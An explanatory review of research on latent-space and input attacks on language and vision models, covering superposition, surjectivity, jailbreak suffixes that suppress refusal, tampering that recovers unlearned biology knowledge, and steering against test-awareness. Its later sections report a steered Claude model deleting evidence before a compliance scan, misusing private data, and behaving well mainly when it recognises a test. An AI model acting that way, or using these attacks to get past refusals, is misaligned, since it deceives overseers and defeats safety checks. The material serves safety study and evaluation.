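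For a more realistic test, the researchers trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. They placed a narrow layer just before the final classification and measured whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. One attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car, for instance, also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship".

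The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were:

| Width of narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

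The overlaps predicted the attacks well when the layer was narrow and poorly when it was wide, but a narrow layer was not always necessary. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

But widening the layer hardly made the network more robust. Overlap fell to a fifth of its original level, while accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points and fell from 20 to 15 percent of accuracy without attack. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the weakness under attack isn't simply a result of low capacity. The small gain under attack is also evidence against overlap between class directions as the main cause of weakness in these networks. Features may still interfere in earlier layers, which the researchers leave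 largely to future work.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a wide network that weakness may not be superposition.

### From input attacks to latent attacks

All of these experiments changed inputs, and overlap helps an input attacker more than a latent one. In the pentagon, the attack moves the latent state from the direction of feature 1 to halfway between features 1 and 2, a distance of 0.59. With orthogonal directions, the distance to the halfway point is 0.71. Superposition therefore makes the required latent change 17 percent smaller and the required input change 47 percent smaller. The input attacker gains more because five inputs all push on the same two latent numbers. When a linear network spreads its features evenly,

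input change = latent change ÷ √(features per dimension)

In the pentagon, an input attacker needs a push of 0.59 ÷ √2.5 = 0.37, compared with 0.59 for a latent attacker. The difference grows as a layer stores more features. With 100 features per dimension and an overlap of 0.1 between the two directions that matter, a latent attacker needs a push of 0.67, only slightly less than if the directions were orthogonal, but an input attacker needs just 0.067. Superposition can therefore make a network much more vulnerable to input changes while making it only slightly more vulnerable to latent ones. The formula assumes that the attacker can adjust every feature separately through the input, which prompts don't allow.

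Superposition gives the latent attacker new routes to a failure. If the pentagon's latent state starts at feature 1, any push of between 0.62 and 1.62 along feature 3 makes the classifier answer 2. If the feature directions were orthogonal, no push along feature 3 could produce that answer. A tester who saw this result might look for the fault in the wrong concept.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for this effect in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. Steering along one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap. The effect remained after they controlled for similarity of meaning, though it was much weaker in GPT-2 Small.

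Their strongest latent edits, which steered with gradients computed from words that strongly activate a feature, had effects about ten times as large, but these effects hardly depended on overlap. The target feature's own gradient worked less well than the gradients of unrelated features. These results also depend on the autoencoders having found the models' real features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

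Gong and colleagues also put text that activates one feature before an ordinary prompt and checked whether words linked to an overlapping feature became more likely. The effect was generally weaker than with latent edits. They then tested larger models with text chosen from overlaps that the two small models shared. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, text chosen for its strong overlap with place names moved place names into the 30 most likely next tokens 28 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for random text. Several other kinds of word showed no clear effect.

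### Rival explanations

The best-known alternative comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help classify ordinary images but can be reversed by a small change, such as a faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of cats. On this view, the network has learned something true about its training data, and the attacker only has to alter the pattern, even if no features overlap.

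Non-robust features cannot easily explain Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic results, because every input in that task is genuine evidence for its class and the attacks disappear when the directions are orthogonal. They are a more plausible alternative explanation in networks trained on real images, which contain many faint patterns.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two explanations. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. Elimadi tested this in a toy model with 30 strong features, representing robust ones, and 70 weak features, representing non-robust ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, networks with ordinary training dropped no features.

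The set-up made this result likely. An attack could change the input by about 1 in total, easily enough to overwhelm a weak feature, which never exceeded 0.2. The explanation still matters for Gorton and Lewis's case. If adversarial training removes features because they are fragile, the drop in superposition may be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

Other explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where tiny changes to many numbers can add up. Suppose a classifier scores an image of 3,072 numbers by adding half of them and subtracting the rest. Changing each number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.6. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move it by 31. This classifier has a single feature, so it has no superposition. The same arithmetic applies to a latent state of 4,096 numbers, where well-chosen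 changes of 0.01 can move a similar score by 41.

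## Can any input produce the attacked states?

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that every latent state of a GPT-style transformer has an input that produces it, if the input can be any sequence of vectors. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost always leads to states that no prompt made of tokens produces.

### Why a layer can reach every output

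In most modern language models, a layer normalises the vector x that it reads from the residual stream before computing what to add back. If LN is the normalisation and f is now the layer's own computation (attention or an MLP), the output is

x + f(LN(x))

Normalisation rescales every vector to a similar length. To show that the layer can output any target y, Jiang and Haghtalab look for an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y.

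1. LN(x) has a limited length, however long x is. A continuous f therefore never returns a vector longer than some number M.
2. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M.
3. Take the ball of all vectors of length up to ‖y‖ + M + 1. F sends every point in this ball to a point in the same ball.
4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. Call that point x*, so F(x*) = x*.
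5. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to x* + f(LN(x*)) = y.

For example, suppose the state is a single number, f always lies between −3 and 3, and the target is 10. An input of 7 gives an output of at most 10, and an input of 13 gives at least 10. The output changes continuously with the input, so some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10.

Since the required input x* differs from the target y only by f(LN(x*)), it lies within a distance M of y. But the proof does not show that x* resembles the embedding of a real token.

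### Which parts of a network are surjective

Without the residual connection, the same components can leave outputs out of reach:

| Component | Surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MLP alone (ReLU or GeLU) | Not for many choices of weights | If all the weights into one output number are positive, that number has a lower limit |
| Attention alone | Not for many choices of weights | With some weights, a small first output keeps the second one small too |
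| MLP or attention, with normalisation first and a residual connection | Always | The fixed-point proof |
| Retention, a simpler form of attention | Almost always | A separate proof |

The toy network's second latent number, x₂², resembles the MLP in the first row because it is never negative. If the network instead computed x₂ plus a bounded term, some input would trigger failure B.

When every layer is surjective, so is the whole stack. GPT-style transformers consist of layers of the third kind, and the proof also covers a whole sequence of vectors at once. Any set of states that a latent attacker creates at one layer could therefore come from some set of input embeddings. But the states would match only from that layer onwards. Earlier layers would contain different states, which affect later tokens through attention, so the reply to those embeddings could still diverge from the reply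 under attack after the first token.

Jiang and Haghtalab also looked for such inputs in GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. Gradient descent found input vectors for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token. But they used one input vector for each output token, so they had to know the whole text in advance. They point out that an attacker could not use this method to extract information the attacker did not already have.

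Ordinary text generation is more restricted, because the model's first output becomes part of its next input. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to the vector at each position, so the second output vector can be only a limited distance from the first. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that no GPT-style transformer can produce every pair of output vectors this way, but their result doesn't show that any particular text is impossible to generate.

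A robot controller gets a new observation before each action, which gives an attacker a new chance to intervene. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in this setting, almost any sequence of actions can be produced by some sequence of observations. But they let an observation be any vector, and a real camera cannot produce every vector.

### Reconciling the claims

Casper and colleagues remark that layer maps are not usually surjective. This is clearly true of their image classifier, ResNet-50. Just before the point where they attacked it, the model applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No image can therefore produce a negative number there, although a latent attacker could. In their language models, the remark is true if the inputs must be tokens, but not if they can be arbitrary vectors.

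The states an outsider can reach therefore depend on the inputs they can send. People who run an open-weight model can feed it any embeddings, so the fixed-point proof applies to them directly. Users of a text interface can send only tokens, so the result for steered states applies to them. Users who can send images fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Inputs made of continuous numbers

A vision-language model encodes an image as vectors, which enter the language model alongside the token embeddings and need not match any token. Models that accept audio can handle sound similarly. Systems that retrieve documents usually add text to the prompt, and text is discrete. But a system that fed stored embeddings directly into the model would let whoever controls those embeddings supply continuous inputs.

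Images still cannot produce every set of vectors. Pixel values have a fixed range, and the encoder limits which vectors they can map to. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns an image of 338,688 numbers into 576 vectors with about 2.4 million numbers in total. A smooth map cannot fill a space with more dimensions than its input has, so almost all combinations of these vectors correspond to no image. IDEFICS2, another vision-language model, turns 442,368 numbers into only 262,144, so the dimension argument does not apply to it.

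Images can nevertheless have much the same effect as steering. Balakrishnan and Phute (2025), in *VISOR++*, first recorded the latent states of these two models under steering. They then optimised an image to bring the models' unsteered states as close as possible to the recorded ones. To measure the effect, they offered each model two answers and calculated the average probability of the one that refused or flattered the user:

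| Aim and model | No steering | Written instruction | Steering vector | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.334 | 0.417 |
| Less refusal, IDEFICS2 | 0.520 | 0.565 | 0.300 | 0.231 |
| More refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.643 | 0.824 | 0.934 | 0.831 |
| More refusal, IDEFICS2 | 0.520 | 0.832 | 0.817 | 0.940 |
| Less flattery, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
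| Less flattery, IDEFICS2 | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.367 | 0.394 |

The images usually changed the models' behaviour almost as much as the steering vectors did, and sometimes more. Written instructions increased refusal but did not reduce it. This is weak evidence about text in general, because the researchers optimised the images but not the instructions. They report only the models' behaviour, so we don't know how close the images brought the latent states to their targets.

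Finding these images required access to the models' weights. When Balakrishnan and Phute tested images made for the first two models on seven other models, refusal scores fell by at most 0.048.

Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to requests in 22 model settings. The image clearly changed the overall tendency to refuse in 17 settings, increasing it in ten and reducing it in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8 percent of harmful requests without the image and 29.3 percent with it.

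They then tested whether a latent edit could reproduce the image's effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they averaged the change that the image made to the latent state at the last input token, in layer 18 of 36. Out of 100 harmless requests, the model refused 44 without the image and 81 with it. Adding the average change to text-only requests raised refusals to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the image lowered them to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. One fixed edit at one position accounted for about half of the image's effect, which is good evidence that a real input and a latent edit can act partly through the same change.

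An input's position also limits which states it can change. In that model, the image came after the request, so it could not have changed the states at the request's tokens, whereas activation steering usually changes those too. No suffix or later image can match a steered state at an earlier token, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may not need to.

### How close an input has to come

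An image file has a finite number of pixels, each with a finite number of possible values, so image files, like prompts, can produce only finitely many states. If an input had to match an attacked state exactly, images would fail that test as surely as text, despite the results with images in these experiments.

A reply usually depends on a region of latent states, not on a single point. Suppose the highest-scoring next token leads the second by a margin m, and moving the latent state by a distance s changes any token's score by at most K × s. The lead then shrinks by at most 2Ks, so the choice of token stays the same whenever

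s < m / (2K)

With m = 4 and K = 2, every state within a distance of 1 of the attacked state gives the same next token. A prompt would only have to produce one of these states, even if no prompt produces the attacked state itself. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can come.

A rough calculation shows why prompt length matters. Imagine that the last-token states of N inputs lie at random in a ball of radius 1, in a space with n dimensions, with the attacked state at the centre. The fraction of the ball within distance r of the centre is rⁿ, so the nearest input is typically at about

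r = N^(−1/n)

For a latent state of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an image the size of LLaVA's, this gives:

| Input | Number of possible inputs | Distance to the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | about 10⁹⁰ | 0.95 |
| 2,000 tokens | about 10⁹⁰¹⁰ | 0.006 |
| One image | about 10⁸¹⁵⁶⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁹⁹ |

Short prompts leave almost the whole ball empty, even though there are 10⁹⁰ of them. If latent states were spread at random, prompts of 2,000 tokens would produce states very close to any point in the ball. Real latent states are not spread at random, and there may be directions in which no prompt moves them far. If no long prompt produces a state near the attacked ones, the reason must be how the model arranges its states, not a shortage of prompts.

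An input can also exist but be impossible to find, as in Christiano's example of a text containing the factors of RSA-2048. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their proof gives no efficient way to find an input. They do not find this reassuring, because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful outputs and people keep finding jailbreaks in practice.

### Do jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction?

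Measuring the refusal direction is a more specific test than measuring overall distance. If removing this direction imitates what jailbreaks do, successful jailbreaks should also weaken it. Arditi and colleagues tested this in Qwen 1.8B Chat with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to stop a model refusing. They ran 128 harmful requests without a suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. They then measured the cosine similarity between the latent state at the last token and the refusal direction.

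The similarity was high for harmful requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended more to the suffix and wrote much less along the refusal direction.

The suffix and the latent edit had a similar result, but the edit erases the refusal signal after the model has computed it, whereas the suffix stopped much of the signal from forming. The suffix's effect is direct evidence that an input can greatly reduce the component that the edit removes, even though the rest of the latent state differs. However, Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix in one small model.

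*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that jailbreak prompts reduce the similarity between a model's latent states and the refusal direction, and it removes that direction to simulate the worst jailbreak. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when models still refused harmful requests reworded to look harmless, their refusal features had changed little. The two models in the study differed in other features, so the same jailbreak may work differently in different models.

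*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that replacing a harmful object in an image almost eliminated the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B. A weak signal could mean that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse, which is what removing the refusal direction is supposed to cause. It could also mean that the model doesn't recognise the harm and so has no reason to refuse. The researchers favour the second explanation for their images because they think refusal depends on whether the model perceives harmful content.

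Other results show that refusal can change with little change in this signal. Zhang and colleagues measured a closely related refusal direction in five vision-language models. When they added the blank image, this measure and refusals rose or fell together in three of the models. In the other two, refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 percentage points, but the measure hardly changed.

Arditi and colleagues' comparison of attacks also suggests that there is more than one route to a harmful answer. With Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time. GCG, which optimises a separate prompt for each request, succeeded 36 percent of the time. A tester who used only the latent edit with the system prompt in place would have badly underestimated how often prompts could succeed. Without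 the system prompt, the edit succeeded 62.9 percent of the time. In Qwen 7B, the edit and GCG both succeeded about 79 percent of the time.

Training may affect how much a single direction controls refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that teaching a model to begin its refusals in varied ways can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove just one. In such a model, a jailbreak might suppress refusal along directions that the usual measurement misses.

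### An experiment that could settle the question

The closest existing experiment is Akar's search for text that imitates a steering vector. Its partial success against refusal is hard to interpret because the refusal vector itself was weak. When Akar applied that vector directly to Gemma-2-2B, the model gave harmful answers to at most half of 22 test requests, whereas the "answer in German" vector worked 90 percent of the time. Text that copied the refusal vector perfectly might also have failed half the time.

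A better test would separate three questions: whether a suitable input exists, how close inputs come to the attacked state, and whether a search can find them. It could run as follows:

1. Plant a trojan with a known trigger in an open vision-language model. Then build latent attacks that cause the trojan's behaviour and others that stop the model refusing, using both steering vectors and PGD.
2. Vary each attacked state slightly and record which changes preserve the behaviour. This gives a target region, so the test does not require an exact match.
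3. Search separately for text and for images that bring the model's states into that region. Use the same amount of compute for every target.
4. For each input that causes the failure, including jailbreaks found in other ways, undo only the part of its internal change that matches the latent attack. Check whether normal behaviour returns, and compare the result with undoing a random change of the same size.

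The trojan tests the search, because its trigger is known to exist. A search that cannot find it is too weak to show that no input produces the attacked states. If the search found the trigger but never came near the states that stop refusal, the critics' case would be much stronger, at least for that model and that kind of input. If inputs did reach those states, and undoing the shared change restored refusal, the latent attack would have identified a mechanism that outsiders could use. An input that caused the same failure from outside the target region would show that the model was vulnerable by a route the latent attack had not found.

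## Do latent attacks reveal failures or create them?

A harmful reply under a latent attack may reveal a fault already in the model, or the perturbation may have supplied the behaviour, in which case a safe model would have failed in the same way. An attacker with enough freedom can produce any output, so success alone does not show that the failure was already in the model. For example, Fort made a model answer "1 + 2" with a poem about soldiers and death, which nobody would call a hidden fault.

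It is easier to tell whether an attack reveals or creates knowledge than whether it reveals or creates a disposition. A perturbation can supply an answer only if the attacker used that answer to build it, so a tester can check for existing knowledge by building the perturbation with one set of questions and scoring the model on another. The same method does not show whether a model was already willing to obey harmful requests, because a perturbation that pushes it towards "yes" works as well on new requests as on those used to build it.

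### Controls

One control is to use the same perturbation for every prompt. Che and colleagues built theirs from 64 questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology knowledge, and excluded those questions from scoring. With four options per question, the 64 answers take up 128 bits. The perturbation covered about a dozen tokens with 4,096 numbers each, so it was large enough to store them, but those answers would not help with other questions. A model with no relevant knowledge would get about 250 of 1,000 new questions right and would rarely exceed 280 by chance.

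If such a model got 400 right, its weights most likely contained some of the answers after all. The perturbation might also have made it use a trick, such as picking the longest option. A tester can estimate how much such tricks add to the score by running the same attack on a model that has not unlearned anything.

The size limit ε also makes it harder for the attacker to create the behaviour rather than reveal it. But nobody has a principled way to choose ε, so a small successful perturbation only suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. It would be stronger evidence if perturbations within the same limit failed to produce the behaviour in a model known to be safe.

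Testers can also try random perturbations of the same size. If these cause the failure too, the attack may simply have damaged the model. This control is weak for attacks that use projected gradient descent. A gradient search will be more effective than random noise in almost any model, whether or not the model has a hidden fault, because it finds changes whose effects add up instead of largely cancelling out. Random perturbations are more informative when the tester has chosen a direction because of what it represents, without searching for bad behaviour.

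### Recovering unlearned knowledge

In early 2024, Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to successfully extract information that unlearning had supposedly deleted, across several models and datasets. Because these attacks push a model only towards an agreeable opening phrase, any deleted facts that follow must come from the model, apart from lucky guesses.

They also found that embedding attacks triggered harmful behaviour more efficiently than prompt attacks or fine-tuning did. This result is harder to interpret, because the agreeable opening supplies the compliance that safety training had suppressed.

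Che and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions during training with each method, and added one model released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They also took nine existing variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for or wrote text: GCG, two other automatic token searches (AutoPrompt and BEAST), a method in which another language model proposes and revises the text (PAIR), and a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks fall into two groups that need to be kept apart:

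- Two changed latent states: one perturbed the embeddings and the other perturbed layer 5.
- Four changed weights. One pruned the model, one fine-tuned it on ordinary encyclopedia text ("benign" fine-tuning), and two fine-tuned it on biology texts. Of these last two, one adjusted all the weights and the other used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead.

To compare unlearning methods, the researchers calculated a score that rewards forgetting biology and penalises any loss of general ability:

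unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio score − score from guessing)

An unlearning score of 1 means the model can only guess on biology questions but has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96.

The next table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each method. Guessing scores 0.25.

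| Method | How it suppresses the knowledge | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on biology texts | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs latent states on biology texts | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | The same, under latent attack | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
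| Representation noising | Pushes latent states towards noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Sends latent states in perpendicular directions | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Projects latent states to harm biology answers | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

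Across the eight methods, the best input attack raised the score by between 4 and 5 points on average, and the best tampering attack raised it by 34. A developer who used only the five input attacks would have concluded that most of these methods worked.

The scores appear to reflect recovered knowledge. None of the tampered models in the table scored above 0.71, the original model's score after tampering. Tampering raised the original's score by only one point, and input attacks raised it by five, so tricks for answering multiple-choice questions probably account for a small part of the 34-point average gain.

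But fine-tuning was especially effective, so the tampering column is mostly evidence about attacks on weights. Fine-tuning also gives the strongest sign that the knowledge survived. One attack trained the model for a single step on 64 excerpts from biology papers without hazardous content, and the score rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on these excerpts could hardly have taught the model the missing material.

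Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, with just one of nine fine-tuning variants raising its score by more than ten points. But the TAR and gradient-difference models often produced text that was not fluent, so TAR's resistance has little practical use.

All the models descend from a Llama model that had learned the biology, so the experiments don't show what the attacks do to a model that never knew it. A model trained on data that excluded the subject would provide this missing control. If a latent attack raised its score too, some of the apparent recovery would have to come from the attack.

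### Do latent attacks predict the success of prompts?

The same experiments tested Casper's hypothesis that models resistant to internal attacks also tend to resist prompts their developers did not foresee. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the increase in WMDP-Bio score from each tampering attack with the increase from the best of the five input attacks. Across the 65 models, those with larger increases from embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning or benign fine-tuning also tended to have larger increases from the best input attack.

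Part of that relationship may arise because attacks can raise some models' scores more than others. A version of the model from early in unlearning might still score 0.65, so no attack can raise it by much, while a later version that scores 0.26 can rise much further. Mixing early and late versions would therefore make the increases from different attacks correlate, even if the attacks had nothing else in common. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models with higher unlearning scores. They also acknowledge that the 65 models are not independent, since eight versions come from each training run.

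In a stricter test, team members at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the institute's input attack on the same models and kept its details from the rest of the team. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the attack's results. Both change weights rather than activations, so this test gives little evidence that latent attacks predict how models respond to unfamiliar prompts.

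Results on one set of questions were also poor predictors of results on another. On the institute's separate test of biology knowledge, ordinary WMDP-Bio scores left part of the variation in scores unexplained, and WMDP-Bio scores under most tampering attacks correlated only weakly with that part. Pruning and benign fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

Tampering attacks did add some information beyond the results of input attacks. The researchers fitted linear regressions to predict the success of the strongest input attack on each model, leaving out one unlearning method at a time to test the predictions. With three attacks as predictors, the share of variation explained (R²) was 0.77 when all three were input attacks and 0.82 when tampering attacks could also be chosen. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average input attack.

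It is unclear how much of that gain comes from latent-space attacks. Of the five sets of three attacks with the smallest prediction errors, four included some form of fine-tuning, two included the embedding attack, and none included the layer-5 attack. The set with the smallest error combined the embedding attack with BEAST and PAIR, but it explained only 59 percent of the variation, while a set that used benign fine-tuning explained 82 percent.

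The researchers also looked for common patterns with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. Three components explained 89 percent of the variation in the success of the 11 attacks. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) presented this as evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

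The figure supports that less than it seems to. The five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a single component could capture most of what they measured. Tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with input attacks, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that they work through different mechanisms. Two attacks can also succeed on the same models without sharing a mechanism, because unlearning may have been less thorough in those models.

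The fine-tuning results support a different claim, that a tampering attack can give a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Neither kind of latent-space attack has a comparable result. In the talk, Casper recommended fine-tuning attacks even to developers who keep their weights private. He argued that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other way of bringing out harmful abilities, including abilities hidden behind an unknown trigger.

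Fine-tuning gave similar results on the nine jailbreaking models. It did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks on every model except the one trained to comply with everything. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of those input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule out a correlation. These experiments also lack the safeguard that a knowledge test provides. The attackers built their perturbations from examples of compliance with harmful requests, so a perturbation that makes a model comply may have added the tendency to comply rather than revealed it.

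### Tests that a model recognises as tests

Before releasing models, developers have used latent edits to study a disposition rather than knowledge, namely whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic's safety report on one of its language models, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, gives the most detailed results.

One experiment placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 artificial scenarios where it could act wrongly for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence. It never did so, but over 80 percent of its replies included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. The result could therefore mean that the model was well behaved or that the scenarios were unconvincing.

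Anthropic looked for directions in the latent state that might represent this suspicion and steered against them at every token position. Ten of the 14 directions came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the latent states for paired prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation.

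Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Steering against the most effective one raised the rate of misaligned actions, meaning the wrongful acts the scenarios invited, to between 8 and 9 percent. For most of the others, the rate was between 1 and 5 percent or stayed at zero. Ten random autoencoder features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions.

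In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. Company emails revealed that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let someone delete files without leaving a record. The model refused to delete the evidence without steering, but when steered against the testing direction, it finished its routine work and then deleted the files.

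This is better evidence of an existing disposition than a successful gradient attack would be. Anthropic chose the directions because they seemed to represent testing or fiction, and did not search for a perturbation that caused misconduct. The paired prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. The edit targeted the model's suspicion that a scenario was a test or fiction, and the model's own later layers turned that change into misconduct.

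The random control has gaps, however. It matched the size of the autoencoder features but not the sizes of the four prompt differences, which varied, and the file deletion came from one of those four. Ten features are also a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions at that strength, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6 percent of the time. The 8 to 9 percent figure is also the highest of 14 results, so the typical effect was smaller.

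Anthropic considers two other explanations. A direction might mix suspicion with ethical behaviour, so removing one also removes some of the other. The company thinks this is unlikely, given what the directions seem to represent, but cannot rule it out. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion case, the model did not discuss whether to delete the files, which was unusual when it misbehaved in the same scenarios without steering.

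Anthropic also tested whether these features matter when nobody edits them, which rules out an edit as the cause of any failure. It collected ten replies to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model that sometimes misbehaved without steering. Among replies that did not mention testing, the activity of four suspicion features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. So the features seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, although they explain little of it.

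The effect of steering depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned testing and never misbehaved without steering. Steering raised misconduct to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it mentioned testing only 10 percent of the time, and misconduct stayed at zero under steering.

Without any steering, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of the first set of scenarios and over 40 percent of those about research sabotage. Even with the most effective edit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed below those rates. Anthropic concludes that the newer model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

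The company repeated the experiment in 50 longer audits, in which another AI model sets up a scenario and probes the target over many turns. Several edits increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. In one audit, the target trained a content filter on private user data marked "do not use", and acknowledged in its reply that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the target going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

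### Later models and stronger controls

Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 at the middle layer with a strength of 0.25 times the average size of the latent state, about the most it could use without garbling the replies. Random features now also had a visible effect. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic used stricter controls, built the same way as the real steering vectors but from pairs of sentences on neutral subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

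| Model and test | Steering against signs of testing | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, automated audits | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour | Similar but weaker rise |
| Opus 4.5, blackmail scenarios | Slight rise with some vectors | No rise |
| Opus 4.5, helping to deceive a user, and flattery | Worse with several vectors, better with some | Sometimes as large a change |
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | Moderate rise, mainly in cooperation with misuse | Smaller or no clear effect |

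The audits of Opus 4.5 show why these controls matter. Steering increased the model's mildly concerning behaviour, and Anthropic attributes part of the increase to steering taking the model outside its normal range of states. Without random features for comparison, the whole increase would have looked like the result of removing the model's suspicion. Ordinary audits had already found the same kinds of behaviour, and steering produced no new or extreme misconduct.

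Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.5 was hiding its abilities in biology, which would be the same kind of failure as suppressed knowledge. Steering against signs of testing, or against refusal, did not significantly change its scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. This is only mild evidence that the model was not holding back, because the steering might have missed whatever would make it do so.

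In Mythos Preview, the edits had little effect on deception, which no audit scored above 4 out of 10. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the same kind of steering had produced "modest increases" in some misbehaviour in that model too. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's latent states largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

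The strength of an edit can change what it appears to show. In another experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered along a feature for unsafe and risky code in an episode where the model had gone looking for credentials. Steering against the feature made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the search, but by making the model refuse. In some other episodes, moderate steering towards the feature increased misconduct, while stronger steering led to refusal. A tester who tried only one strength could miss the failure or misjudge the direction of the feature's effect.

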